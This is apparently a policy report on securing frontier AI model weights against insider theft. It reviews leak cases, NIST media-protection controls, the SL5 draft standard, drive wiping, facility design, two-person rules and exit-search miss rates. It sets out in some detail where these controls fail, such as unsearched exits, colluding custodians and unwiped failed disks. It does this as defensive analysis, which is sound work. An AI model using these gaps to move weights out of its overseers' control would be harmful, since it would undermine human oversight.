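| Case | General route | From first taking to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Copy obtained by an approved recipient | About a week after release | A public download link |
| miqu | Copy held by a customer | Unknown; confirmed within days of the upload | A public upload |
| Ding | Uploads to personal accounts | 19 months | News of his investor pitch, then a search of logs |
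| Li (alleged) | Copy to a personal system | 17 days | A review of security logs |
| Alfozan (alleged) | Recorder hidden in a room | About 2 days | Staff found the device |
| Manning | Discs | About 5 months | A confidant told the authorities |
| Snowden | Portable drive | About 11 months | Newspaper reports |
| Martin | Papers and digital media taken home | Nearly 20 years | Messages sent to an outside company |
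| Teixeira | Notes and printed documents | More than a year | Posts that spread online |

In four of these nine cases, the organisation or the public learned of the loss because somebody published the material. In two more, the person's own messages revealed it. The organisation's own checks were the first to detect a loss only in the cases of Li and Alfozan, and the accounts of both cases come from the accusing side. Google's monitoring caught Ding's last upload, but the company looked for the earlier ones only after news from outside prompted it.

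Evidence sometimes existed long before anyone acted on it. Google's logs contained records of Ding's uploads all along. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that Teixeira's supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and looking up material unrelated to his job, and that some of them deliberately did not report all they knew. In both cases, collecting more data would have done little unless someone had been responsible for reviewing it and willing to raise an alarm.

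All of these people got past whatever screening their employers used. The most telling examples are those who held security clearances, because a clearance requires much closer vetting than private employers usually do. But these cases cannot show that screening is useless, since anyone it turned away never got the access needed to appear on the list.

### Why the public record is a biased sample

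People who get caught are likely to be less careful than those who do not. Suppose 100 careless insiders and 100 careful ones each steal something, and employers catch 90 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. Of the 100 known thieves, 90 would be careless, although careless people committed only half of the thefts. A company that designed its defences around the known cases would be preparing mainly for the thieves who are already easier to catch.

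The known cases also overrepresent people who shared what they took. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to read it, and Teixeira wanted to impress his friends online. Someone who steals weights for a government or a competitor has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the theft leaves few traces because copying a file leaves the original in place. If the person who leaked miqu had kept it on a private server, Mistral might never have known.

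The delays in the table are probably shorter than those for thefts in general, because the table can include only thefts that somebody eventually discovered. By July 2016, Martin had been taking material home for nearly two decades, but his case would not have been on the list because nobody had discovered it yet.

A company that discovers a theft may also settle privately to avoid alarming customers and investors, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet to protect an investigation. None of the nine cases above is a proven operation by a foreign state. This may be because such operations mostly stay secret, as many of RAND's experts believe, or because they are rare.

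The record also leaves out thefts that security measures prevented. If a guard finds a drive in somebody's bag, or an engineer decides against a theft because the room has cameras, the incident seldom reaches a court or a newspaper. Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of attempts succeed, or tell whether searches work better than log reviews, without knowing how many people tried.

Almost none of the known cases involve frontier weights, those of the most capable models of their time. LLaMA and miqu leaked through approved recipients, and miqu was an old model. The employees accused of taking AI secrets are mostly accused of taking documents, code or conversations. None of these cases involves an employee who carried a leading model's weights out of a building on a drive. But a company might not notice or announce such a theft, so its absence from the known cases is weak evidence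 that it has never happened.

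## Controlling drives, backups and discarded hardware

An upload limit strict enough to make the network too slow for stealing model weights also makes it too slow for copying them to a second site or a backup in another building. Staff have to move the weights on drives instead, and the company has to keep these regular, authorised transfers from becoming the easiest way to steal the weights.

### Drives between weight enclaves

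Under the SL5 draft standard, a company may have several weight enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. Thiergart and colleagues require any transfer above the upload limit to go on encrypted physical media. In the earlier example, a model would take 100 days to reach a second site over the network, so nearly every copy moved between enclaves would travel on a drive.

Training one model at several sites at once is much harder than occasionally copying a finished model to another site. During training, machines repeatedly calculate a correction to each parameter, called a gradient. An uncompressed set of gradients takes up about as much space as the weights. Machines ordinarily combine their gradients at every step, often within seconds, which is too fast for a courier. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rule, or may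 need very different methods. In an example they call speculative, sites could train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and exchange gradients by drive once a day.

Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than most training because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which each site can run alone. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between deliveries. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of machines that combined their work only once every 500 steps, with no loss of quality. If a step takes ten seconds, 500 steps take about an hour and a half. Delivering a drive once a day would mean more than 8,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in that result.

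It would also require many courier journeys. If three sites each sent a drive to the other two every day for 90 days, there would be 540 journeys. If couriers lost one drive in a thousand, the chance of losing at least one would be about 42 per cent. Although a drive of gradients is not a copy of the model, someone who already had the starting weights could in principle use every later set of gradients to reproduce the training. The company would therefore have to protect these drives almost as carefully as the weights.

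Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a long-distance network link can withstand a state attacker, even with several approved encryption devices in series. They invite evidence and say it may change the requirement. Choosing between a network link and physical drives involves a trade-off. Attackers can target a link remotely and at any hour, whereas someone has to go near a drive to steal it. But drives require couriers, loading bays and staff who are allowed to write weights to portable media, which a network link does not.

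### Buying, registering and writing a drive

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, has a family of controls called Media Protection (MP). In the catalogue, "media" covers flash drives, memory cards, server disks and magnetic tapes, as well as paper and microfilm.

A drive's record should start when the company buys it. NIST prohibits portable storage devices that have no identifiable owner. For stored media, it describes inventories and a library system in which staff check items out and return them. These records help staff notice when a drive is missing, and the ownership rule keeps out stray drives that may carry malicious software. New drives can carry it too, so NIST suggests that organisations consider wiping them before first use. A register lists only the drives the company knows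 about, and even a complete one does not prove that nobody has made a copy.

Registering drives achieves little if machines also accept unregistered ones. Under the control MP-7, "Media Use", an organisation restricts or prohibits types of media on particular systems. It can put cages over the ports, disable writing to portable devices, or allow only devices it has issued. A company that sends drives between enclaves cannot block every port, so the natural arrangement is to let one or two dedicated machines write to registered drives and to block the ports on the others. The dedicated machines can log who wrote which file to which drive. This arrangement stops casual copying by anyone with a login, but not copying by an administrator who can change the settings or edit the log.

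The US military found it hard to enforce a complete ban on portable storage. In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned USB drives from military computers after a worm called agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified networks. Deputy defence secretary William Lynn later wrote that the infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Troops with poor network connections had relied on portable drives to move files, and in February 2010 the command relaxed the ban to allow approved, government-owned devices as a last resort.

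The ban was meant to block malicious software and did little to stop people from copying secrets. Manning was able to copy her files a little over a year after it began because the classified computers at her base could still write discs. After WikiLeaks began publishing the files, the Pentagon ordered staff to disable writing to removable media on classified computers. In a December 2010 order, the Air Force threatened to court-martial anyone who used such media on classified systems.

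Even then, some machines kept the ability to write to removable media because operations depended on it. Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a Senate committee in March 2011 that those machines were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that two people had to operate together.

Exceptions like these tend to go to technical staff, as they did at the National Security Agency in Snowden's time, and technical staff often also have the widest access. The design of a weight enclave includes such an exception, because the draft makes drives the only way to move a large file.

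### Encryption and custody in transit

If a courier loses an encrypted drive, whoever finds it cannot read the weights without the key. Encryption therefore protects weights in transit better than any locked box, as long as the people who carry the drive cannot get the key. It fails if someone writes the weights to the drive before turning encryption on, or sends the key along with the drive. It also leaves no record of who has handled or copied the drive. A thief can copy the encrypted contents, put the drive back, and keep the copy for years in case the key leaks.

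In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing the risk of unencrypted drives by having AI chips encrypt weights before the surrounding server can handle them, so that the machine writing the drive would never hold a readable copy. They acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this.

NIST's control MP-5, "Media Transport", requires an organisation to protect and track media during transport, document the transport and limit the work to authorised people. NIST mentions locked containers as well as encryption, and allows outside couriers. An optional addition requires one identified person to be responsible for the media throughout the journey. That person can hand over the responsibility, as long as it is always clear who has it.

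A custody record shows who had the drive and when, so staff notice a loss quickly and an investigator knows whom to ask. But the record depends on the honesty of the people who sign it, and every signature may be genuine even if the courier is the thief.

When a drive arrives, staff can compare its serial number and seals with the sender's record, and software can check a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. These checks detect a swapped drive or an altered file, but not someone who only read the drive on the way, because reading leaves the contents unchanged.

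The receiving machine has to accept a device that has been outside the building, as the laptop in the agent.btz case did. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen external data before it enters their systems, but Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether a drive from the company's own second enclave counts as external.

### Wiping and destroying media

After the receiving site has copied the data, the drive still holds a full set of weights. NIST requires organisations to wipe media before they reuse them, throw them away or let them leave the organisation's control. For advice on how to do this, it refers to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) revised in September 2025 for the first time since 2014.

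In their public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard described three methods of sanitizing a drive. Clearing overwrites all the storage that the drive's user can reach, which protects against ordinary recovery tools. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for the most advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially usable. Destroying gives the same protection but also ends the drive's use as storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard assumed that a state that wants the data has a laboratory that advanced. Clearing is therefore too weak for a company that expects attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

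Overwriting works especially badly on flash memory, the technology in USB sticks and solid-state drives. These drives contain spare storage that the user cannot reach, and they move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard gave the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900. The other 124 gigabytes may still contain old data after the user overwrites the rest. That is about twice the size of the 62.5-gigabyte compressed model in the earlier example, although the leftover data would probably be scattered fragments, not a complete file.

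Overwriting a drive, even many times, may not reach all of its storage. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes, but the two authors advise against this because it adds very little protection. Many modern drives have a built-in erase command that reaches all of their storage, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

Cryptographic erasure is a faster way to purge an encrypted drive. The owner destroys the key, which makes the data on the drive unreadable. The sending and receiving sites both need the key to a transfer drive, so the method works only if they destroy every copy of the key, including backups. Unlike other methods, it also works on a drive the company has lost. A company can limit how long a stolen drive is worth keeping by using a new key for each journey and destroying it on arrival.

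The final edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* gives less practical instruction than the one it replaced. According to NIST's announcement, it concentrates on how to run a wiping programme. It still details cryptographic erasure, but for other techniques it now recommends following the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard approved by the organisation running the programme.

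The control catalogue is more specific about records. One addition to the wiping control calls for a record of the type of media, the files on them, the method, the date and time, and the people who approved, performed and checked the work. Another requires dual authorisation, meaning that two technically qualified people must carry out the wiping. NIST's reasons include the risk that a person falsely claims to have wiped something. Two people could still conspire to make the same false claim, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder.

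Another optional control bans media that are hard to wipe, which NIST says include solid-state drives and USB storage. A company that adopted this control could use magnetic disks for transfers. Writing a terabyte to a magnetic disk takes about an hour instead of 17 minutes, but the extra time would hardly matter for a daily delivery.

Destruction is the last resort for a drive that no longer responds to commands. The July draft lists disintegration, incineration, melting, pulverising and shredding, but advises against pulverising and shredding for anything but the least sensitive data. Modern drives store data so densely that even a small fragment can hold a lot. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read.

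### Storage that nobody thinks of as removable

A company that follows all these rules for its transfer drives may still lose weights when it reuses or discards other hardware. NIST's wiping control covers all media that an organisation reuses or discards, "whether or not the media is considered removable". Its examples include storage inside printers, copiers, laptops and network equipment.

Technicians remove server disks when they break. If a data centre has 10,000 disks and 1.5 per cent fail each year, technicians carry out about three a week. Staff cannot overwrite a disk that no longer accepts commands, but a laboratory may still be able to read it. A disk from a large storage system may contain only a small part of a model, but a disk from a server that runs the model may well hold all of it so that the server can restart quickly.

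The manufacturer may want the failed part back under warranty. Chandramouli and Hibbard list vendor repairs among the ways media leave an organisation's control. Some manufacturers sell a warranty that lets the customer keep and destroy failed disks, which seems a small expense compared with the value of the weights. The problem is larger for a company that rents its computing power, because a cloud customer usually has no access to the physical disks. The July draft notes that cryptographic erasure may then be the only workable way to purge them. The customer has to arrange the encryption before storing anything sensitive there.

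Backups are full copies that a company keeps away from the main site so that a fire cannot destroy everything. One cartridge of the widely used LTO-9 tape holds 18 terabytes, or 18 copies of the example model. Training also produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let the developer resume after a failure. A long run can leave dozens of these, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model. NIST's storage control requires organisations to protect the media that hold these copies until someone wipes or destroys them, and the usual failure is that people forget an old tape exists.

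Researchers may also keep copies on laptops or test machines for convenience. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes an attacker can use. RAND's 2024 report recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with restricted access. Limiting copies helps with every problem in this section because the company has fewer to track, wipe or destroy.

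### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

The US bank Morgan Stanley lost control of thousands of devices, though no spy or disloyal employee was involved. Bucher (2022) reported that in 2016 the bank's wealth-management business hired a moving and storage company to clear out two data centres and destroy the data on the equipment. According to the business's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company had no experience of destroying data.

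At first the moving company passed the work to a firm that specialised in electronic waste. After that arrangement ended, the movers sold nearly 5,000 items, including hard drives that still held data. The bank apparently believed it had a contractor for data destruction, but nobody was destroying the data after the specialist firm left.

Morgan Stanley's drives began to turn up in online auctions. An IT consultant in Oklahoma bought some with customers' data on them, according to *Oops. Morgan Stanley pays $35 million fine after customer data turns up* (Taylor, 2022). The consultant told the bank that it should at least get some verification of destruction from the vendors it sells equipment to, and the bank bought those drives back. In June 2021 it bought back 14 more from someone else, which were unwiped and held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information, according to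 Sophos' *Morgan Stanley fined millions for selling off devices full of customer PII*. Sophos also quotes the SEC's finding that "the vast majority" of the hard drives from the 2016 clear-out were still missing.

When the bank replaced small servers in its branch offices, it also could not account for 42 of them. These servers stored copies of data to speed up network connections. The SEC found that they had come with encryption but that the bank had not switched it on for years.

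In September 2022 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay a $35 million penalty over failures that affected about 15 million customers. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to National Law Review's *SEC Fines Morgan Stanley $35 Million*.

Encrypting the data from the start, or checking that the contractor had wiped the drives, would have made most of these losses harmless. The bank did neither, although it had strong legal reasons to protect the data. It was also lucky that one of the buyers got in touch, which an intelligence service would not have done if it had bought a used drive containing model weights.

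### What the SL5 draft leaves to other standards

For transfers above the upload limit, Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards" but does not define those safeguards. Its ten control families do not include Media Protection. On its own, the draft gives almost no guidance on what should happen to weights once they leave the building on drives.

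The task force can reasonably answer that it limited the first version to preparations that take a long time, and that a company can write rules for drives much faster than it can put up a shielded building. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6 (IL6), a US Defense Department standard for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. According to the online *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 combines several sets of requirements, including an overlay for classified information and the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

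FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)* lists the 20 controls and additions in the family and marks which belong to its baselines, Class B, Class C and Class D. Class D includes ten, more than Class B or Class C. The table shows the controls that matter most for a drive containing model weights.

| Media control | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit who can access media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
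| Limit which media staff can use on which systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe media before reuse or disposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Store media securely in controlled areas | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect and document transport | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document and verify wiping | No | No | Yes |
| Test wiping equipment | No | No | Yes |
| Put one identified person in charge during transport | No | No | No |
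| Require two people to wipe media | No | No | No |
| Ban media that resist wiping | No | No | No |

No class includes the controls in the last three rows, two of which are the ones aimed most directly at insiders. Other parts of IL6 may add them, since its rules for classified information are stricter. FedRAMP also leaves blanks in the controls it does include. The transport control, for instance, requires an organisation to protect "organization-defined types" of media with "organization-defined controls", and FedRAMP specifies neither.

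These blanks are less reasonable here than in a catalogue that has to suit both hospitals and weapons laboratories, because the SL5 draft itself creates the need to move drives, and a single drive can hold the company's most valuable asset. Until Thiergart and colleagues publish the complete version, a company that follows the draft has to decide for itself whether, for example, one courier may carry a drive alone.

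## Buildings, doors and searches

A weight enclave needs a few approved drives for moving weights and a building that stops people from carrying out any others. The SL5 draft standard bases its building rules on those for the rooms where US intelligence agencies keep their secrets, and those rules mainly control who can enter. Once someone is allowed in, only device bans, supervision and exit searches do much to stop that person from leaving with a drive.

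### Rules borrowed from intelligence agencies

The US Director of National Intelligence issued ICD 705 in 2010. The directive covers sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, the rooms where officials may read, discuss and store the most closely held intelligence. A companion standard and a technical manual set requirements for their walls, locks, alarms and soundproofing.

Thiergart and colleagues adapted these rules mostly by changing the terms. They replaced classified information with "SL5-protected information", meaning protected models and the company's secrets, and a government clearance with the company's own highest vetting tier. A security officer at the company approves the finished facility.

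A company does not have to adopt all of ICD 705. It needs fewer of the rules if it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, and more if it is also worried about sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The draft does not list the rules in the smaller set, but some of the differences are easy to guess. For example, ICD 705 requires walls thick enough that someone outside cannot understand loud speech. Such walls protect a conversation about a new training method, but they do not protect the weights, which are too large to steal by eavesdropping.

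### From the fence to the rack

The outer layers may include a fence, access controls on the building, and controlled areas around the sensitive rooms. They make guards more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches those rooms. They help protect against outsiders, but employees with badges pass through them every day.

Inside, the company divides the space into red zones, where protected information may be stored or processed, and black zones, which have no network path to it. Both can be in the same building. Every machine with network access to protected information has to be in a red zone, and so does every desk from which people use such a machine. If researchers in San Francisco connect to a data centre in Texas, their office needs a red zone too. This division protects against outsiders and the many insiders, such as sales staff, who have no reason to enter a red zone.

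A red zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier to stop outsiders. Pipes and air ducts must not leave gaps in it, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them.

People enter through a vestibule, also called a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Each person has to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them. This stops outsiders from entering and insiders from sharing badges, as Linwei Ding and a colleague apparently did at Google. The draft puts vestibules at exits as well as entrances. However, these checks don't cover what people are carrying.

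Alarm sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes if secrets are in the open ("open storage") and within 15 if they are locked in approved containers ("closed storage"). A running server can't be locked in a safe, so a weight enclave would presumably need the 5-minute response. In the earlier example, copying the 1-terabyte model to a drive took about 17 minutes, so a thief would have copied 300 gigabytes if guards arrived after 5 minutes and 900 if they arrived after 15. Either amount is several times the size of the 62.5-gigabyte compressed model, so a fast response helps less if the machines hold a copy that small.

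Alarms work against outsiders and against staff who enter when the room should be empty, but not against people who are supposed to be there. A large data centre has technicians on site at all hours.

Alarms depend on the people who respond to them. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them 82 years old, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the US government stores highly enriched uranium, and reached the outer wall of the storage building. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to the alarms and that a camera had been broken for months. Y-12 had more layers of protection than most data centres are likely to have.

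A nearby spy may be able to reconstruct data from the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, so the draft requires radio shielding around red zones and separate conditioning of their power supply. Racks that process protected models need a further enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The draft also bans wireless devices and requires all equipment to be wired. Cables from a weight enclave that leave the red zone must run through hardened conduit or alarmed carriers. These measures work against an outsider who listens from nearby and an insider who brings in a transmitter, but not against an insider who carries data out on a portable drive, which does not need to transmit anything.

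### Escorts and two-person presence

Only custodians, the people cleared at the highest tier, may enter a red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier down, needs a custodian with them the whole time, and the company logs what they do. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) has a comparable rule for top-secret government areas, where anyone without an escort must have the appropriate clearance and briefings.

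The draft adds a rule for custodians that two authorised people must be present at all times. Of the layers so far, this one most directly constrains an insider who has every permission, because that person can no longer be alone with the machines.

A two-person rule takes a lot of staff time. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, not counting cover for holidays. Read literally, the rule would require two custodians to stay with a vendor who comes to fix a cooling unit until the job is done.

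The rule also depends on the second person being honest and paying attention. Suppose a company has 100 custodians, pairs them at random for each shift, and two of them work for the same thief. Those two will share a shift about once every 99 shifts, and the chance that they share at least one in a year of 250 shifts is about 92 per cent. Random pairing delays them and makes planning harder, but it probably does not keep them apart for the whole year. If staff can choose their partners, the two can work together immediately.

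The US military's definition of two-person integrity requires each person to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. The SL5 draft uses the same term but explicitly requires only that both people be present. A guard who cannot tell a routine disk replacement from a theft would meet that requirement but add little protection.

The NSA found the two-person rule hard to apply in its own data centres. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, its director announced two-person controls for system administrators. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency had still not extended two-person access to all its data centres and machine rooms, and did not consistently lock its server racks. An AI company would have less experience with such controls and probably more machines to protect.

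### What RAND asks for at each level

In RAND's 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues set out physical measures for each security level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Guards or locks at all times, with two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route in from public space | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards at all times, as well as digital systems |
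| Watching people | Frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly | A record of every entry, both on paper and digitally | Nobody works with the system alone, including authorised staff |
| Devices | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, for example monthly | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Frequent inspection of all machines, for example weekly |
| Ports | Software blocks unapproved USB devices | Staff remove or seal ports the machines do not need | Ports and other communication parts physically removed or disabled |

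Although SL3 is the level meant to stop insiders, the company does not have to supervise everyone until SL5. At SL3, Nevo and colleagues relied instead on software to keep most people who work with the weights from getting a form of access that lets them copy the file. As an alternative, they allowed engineers to work freely on an isolated network, but only if security staff make sure that no storage devices enter or leave the room. They warned that it might become harder over time to be sure that people are not carrying any digital technology.

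In the "device inspections" at SL5, staff check the machines for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and devices that should not be there. These inspections may reveal that somebody has tampered with a server, but they are not searches of people and do not show what anyone has in their bag.

RAND's SL5 also limits the data leaving the isolated network to a total of 50 gigabytes a month, whether it leaves by cable, on a drive or on paper. Each device used to carry the data may hold at most a hundredth of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, each device could hold no more than 10 gigabytes, and removing the whole file would take 20 months. The 62.5-gigabyte compressed version would take about five weeks. Weights may leave only inside special protective hardware. This is stricter than the SL5 draft, under which an approved encrypted drive can carry a whole model. But the limit applies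 only to declared drives, so the company still has to find undeclared ones.

### Bans without searches

Thiergart and colleagues included no search of people leaving in the draft's physical controls. The draft's device ban is narrower than RAND's. It appears among the rules on signal leakage and covers wireless devices, so it does not apply to a plain portable drive. The US rules for SCIFs, ICD 705, restrict portable electronics more broadly. A company that adopts that part of ICD 705 would close the gap, but the draft does not specify which parts to adopt.

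The NIST catalogue does include a suitable control, in which guards check at the perimeter for "exfiltration of information or removal of system components" as often as the organisation chooses. Later versions of the draft may add it, since a company can hire guards fairly quickly. But a search area needs space, lockers and a route that everyone has to take, and these are much easier to plan before construction begins.

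Even intelligence agencies have often relied on people to obey device bans. In June 2023, after Jack Teixeira's leaks, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told the military to plan for electronic device detectors in all its SCIFs by September 2024, which suggests that many did not have them. In 2016, after Harold Martin's arrest, a former member of the NSA's hacking unit told the Washington Post that Disneyland had more physical checks than the NSA, though NSA guards would probably stop someone with a full bag.

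Searching staff as they leave is not unusual in other industries. Apple searched the bags of its shop workers in California, and Amazon's warehouse contractors screened workers for stolen goods. In both cases, workers sued to be paid for the time. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that federal law did not entitle the warehouse workers to pay for screening that they said took about 25 minutes a day, but California's highest court ruled in 2020 that Apple had to pay under state law. An AI company can clearly afford the wages, but researchers with offers from rival companies might not put up with the queue.

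### How often searches miss things

The best-known measurements of how well guards search people come from US airports. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, sent undercover testers through ordinary checkpoints with mock explosives or banned weapons. ABC News reported in June 2015 that the testers got through in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of about 96 per cent. Roth later told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special training and that the results were consistent across eight airports. He blamed the equipment, the procedures and the staff.

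His office ran another round of tests in 2017. The results are classified, but ABC News reported, citing an unnamed source, that the miss rate was about 80 per cent. The difference is weak evidence of improvement, because the number and difficulty of the later tests are not public.

These figures apply only loosely to a person leaving a data centre with a drive. Airport staff have to search more than two million strangers a day, most of them in a hurry and carrying bags full of permitted electronics. Guards at a red zone have some advantages, because there are far fewer people to search, the company can make them leave their belongings outside, and any storage device is suspicious. But a storage device can be much smaller than a weapon, and airport scanners are designed to detect weapons and explosives. Guards at a data centre also see the same faces every day and may stop expecting to find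 anything.

Experiments provide some evidence of that last problem. In a 2005 study in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of this effect disappeared if people could correct a hasty answer, so its size depends on the task. But a guard at a weight enclave might check hundreds of people a day for years without meeting one thief, so thieves would be far rarer than the tools were in the 2005 study.

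Airports deal with this by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners see. A data centre could have trusted staff carry out dummy drives, which would keep the guards alert and measure how many drives they miss. RAND's SL3 already includes tests in which people play attackers trying to gain physical access. Extending these tests to exit searches would give a company a far better estimate of its guards' miss rate than airport data could.

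Checking people on both entry and exit helps little if each check is poor. At the 2015 miss rate, two independent checks would still miss about 92 per cent of attempts. A weak search may still deter an engineer with a career to lose, because even a one-in-five chance of prison is a lot to risk over a grievance, but a foreign intelligence service that has recruited the engineer may consider the same odds quite good.

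### Why a data centre is harder than a reading room

A SCIF can be a single office where a few people read documents and talk. The data centre campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has eight planned buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space. A company that built to the draft would have to shield, alarm and inspect whatever part of such a site could reach protected information. Common standards would not help it much. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the most widely used standards were not written for AI training and rarely recommend enough protection against signal leakage outside classified sites.

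The equipment also breaks often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At that rate of about six hardware interruptions a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 37 a day. Many of these, though not all, require someone to open a rack, and each visit brings a technician, tools and spare parts through the doors. After some visits, a part also has to leave the building. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* says that many facilities still assess their security with checklists written for slower, more predictable sites, although racks and hardware change constantly.

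Security risks begin during construction, which involves thousands of people. The standard cautionary example is the US embassy in Moscow, which the United States let Soviet workers build from 1979. It stopped the work in 1985 after finding listening devices in the structure, and moved in only in 2000, after American crews had rebuilt the top floors. AI companies often expand a campus while part of it is already running, so construction crews may be working close to model weights in use. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that some components could also carry hidden Chinese backdoors into data centres, and that the available remedies involve hard trade-offs.

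Vendors and utility staff may be able to cause harm without entering a red zone. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that a saboteur can stop a data centre through its water or power supply. It also cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. The survey measures concern rather than how often break-ins or thefts occur.

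An AI company may not own the building that holds its weights or employ the guards. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle provides the computing service, and OpenAI uses it, each with its own staff and contractors. Nevo and colleagues thought this limited what a company can rent. At SL4, they wrote, a cloud provider has to give the customer's hardware at least a separate room, and they doubted that standard cloud services could meet the level at all. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* lists threats from other tenants alongside insider threats, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

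Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much separation is enough, including whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several red zones share. Depending on the answers, a company that leases space could have to move.

### Cost, time and the objection about speed

Public estimates of the cost are rough. Nevo put full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, but large AI data centres cost about that much anyway, so the figure does not show how much the security would add. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle planned to spend some $40 billion on chips for Abilene alone.

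Construction at Abilene began in June 2024, and the first computers were running by September 2025. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much longer building to their standard would take. Nevo believes no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposed starting with small government pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones.

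Many people object to rules like these mainly because they think the rules would slow research down. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless only a few dozen people have access to them, while others considered that restriction unnecessary or unworkable. In *Security*, a talk to AI researchers, Thiergart (2025) conceded much of the objection, saying that US clearances take too long for the industry, strict compartments would reduce productivity too much, and engineers will not move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

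Thiergart's answer was to adapt government practice where possible and invent something new where not. The draft does this by letting researchers stay in a city office if it has a red zone, and by running most experiments outside the weight enclaves, under looser rules. The SL5 Task Force asks companies only to be able to switch to this way of working within six months, not to adopt it now, and Nevo argued that having this option does not in itself slow anything down.

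That is a good reply to anyone who fears losing a race next year, but it leaves two difficulties. First, a company cannot add a shielded building in six months, so it has to pay for one before knowing whether it will need it. Second, the draft's rules are hard to reconcile with its promise of productive research. Every desk on the SL5 network has to be in a red zone, where only custodians may go without an escort. Read literally, this means a company with 300 researchers on that network would have to clear all of them at the highest tier or have custodians sit with them all day. The first option gives many more people unescorted access to red zones, and the second would be hard to sustain. The task force may well intend something more flexible, such as separate rules for offices and machine rooms, but version 0.1 does not provide it.

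A data center that only runs finished models avoids much of this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites of this kind, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. Few researchers would need to go inside. Such a site would suit a government agency or an emergency service, but a company would still have to train its models elsewhere.

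## Making sure no one person can take readable weights

Guards miss some drives and couriers lose others, so a company also has to make a missing drive useless to whoever has it. If the drive is encrypted, a thief still has to get the key or find a machine that has already decrypted the weights. The company has to arrange its keys, machines and approvals so that no single employee can do either.

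### Encrypted files and small keys

Modern encryption commonly uses 256-bit keys, which have about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to try. RAND's 2024 report recommends at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits from SL2 upwards. At SL2 the company also has to keep its keys in a key management system, which stores them securely and controls who can use them, so that nobody leaves a readable key in an ordinary file.

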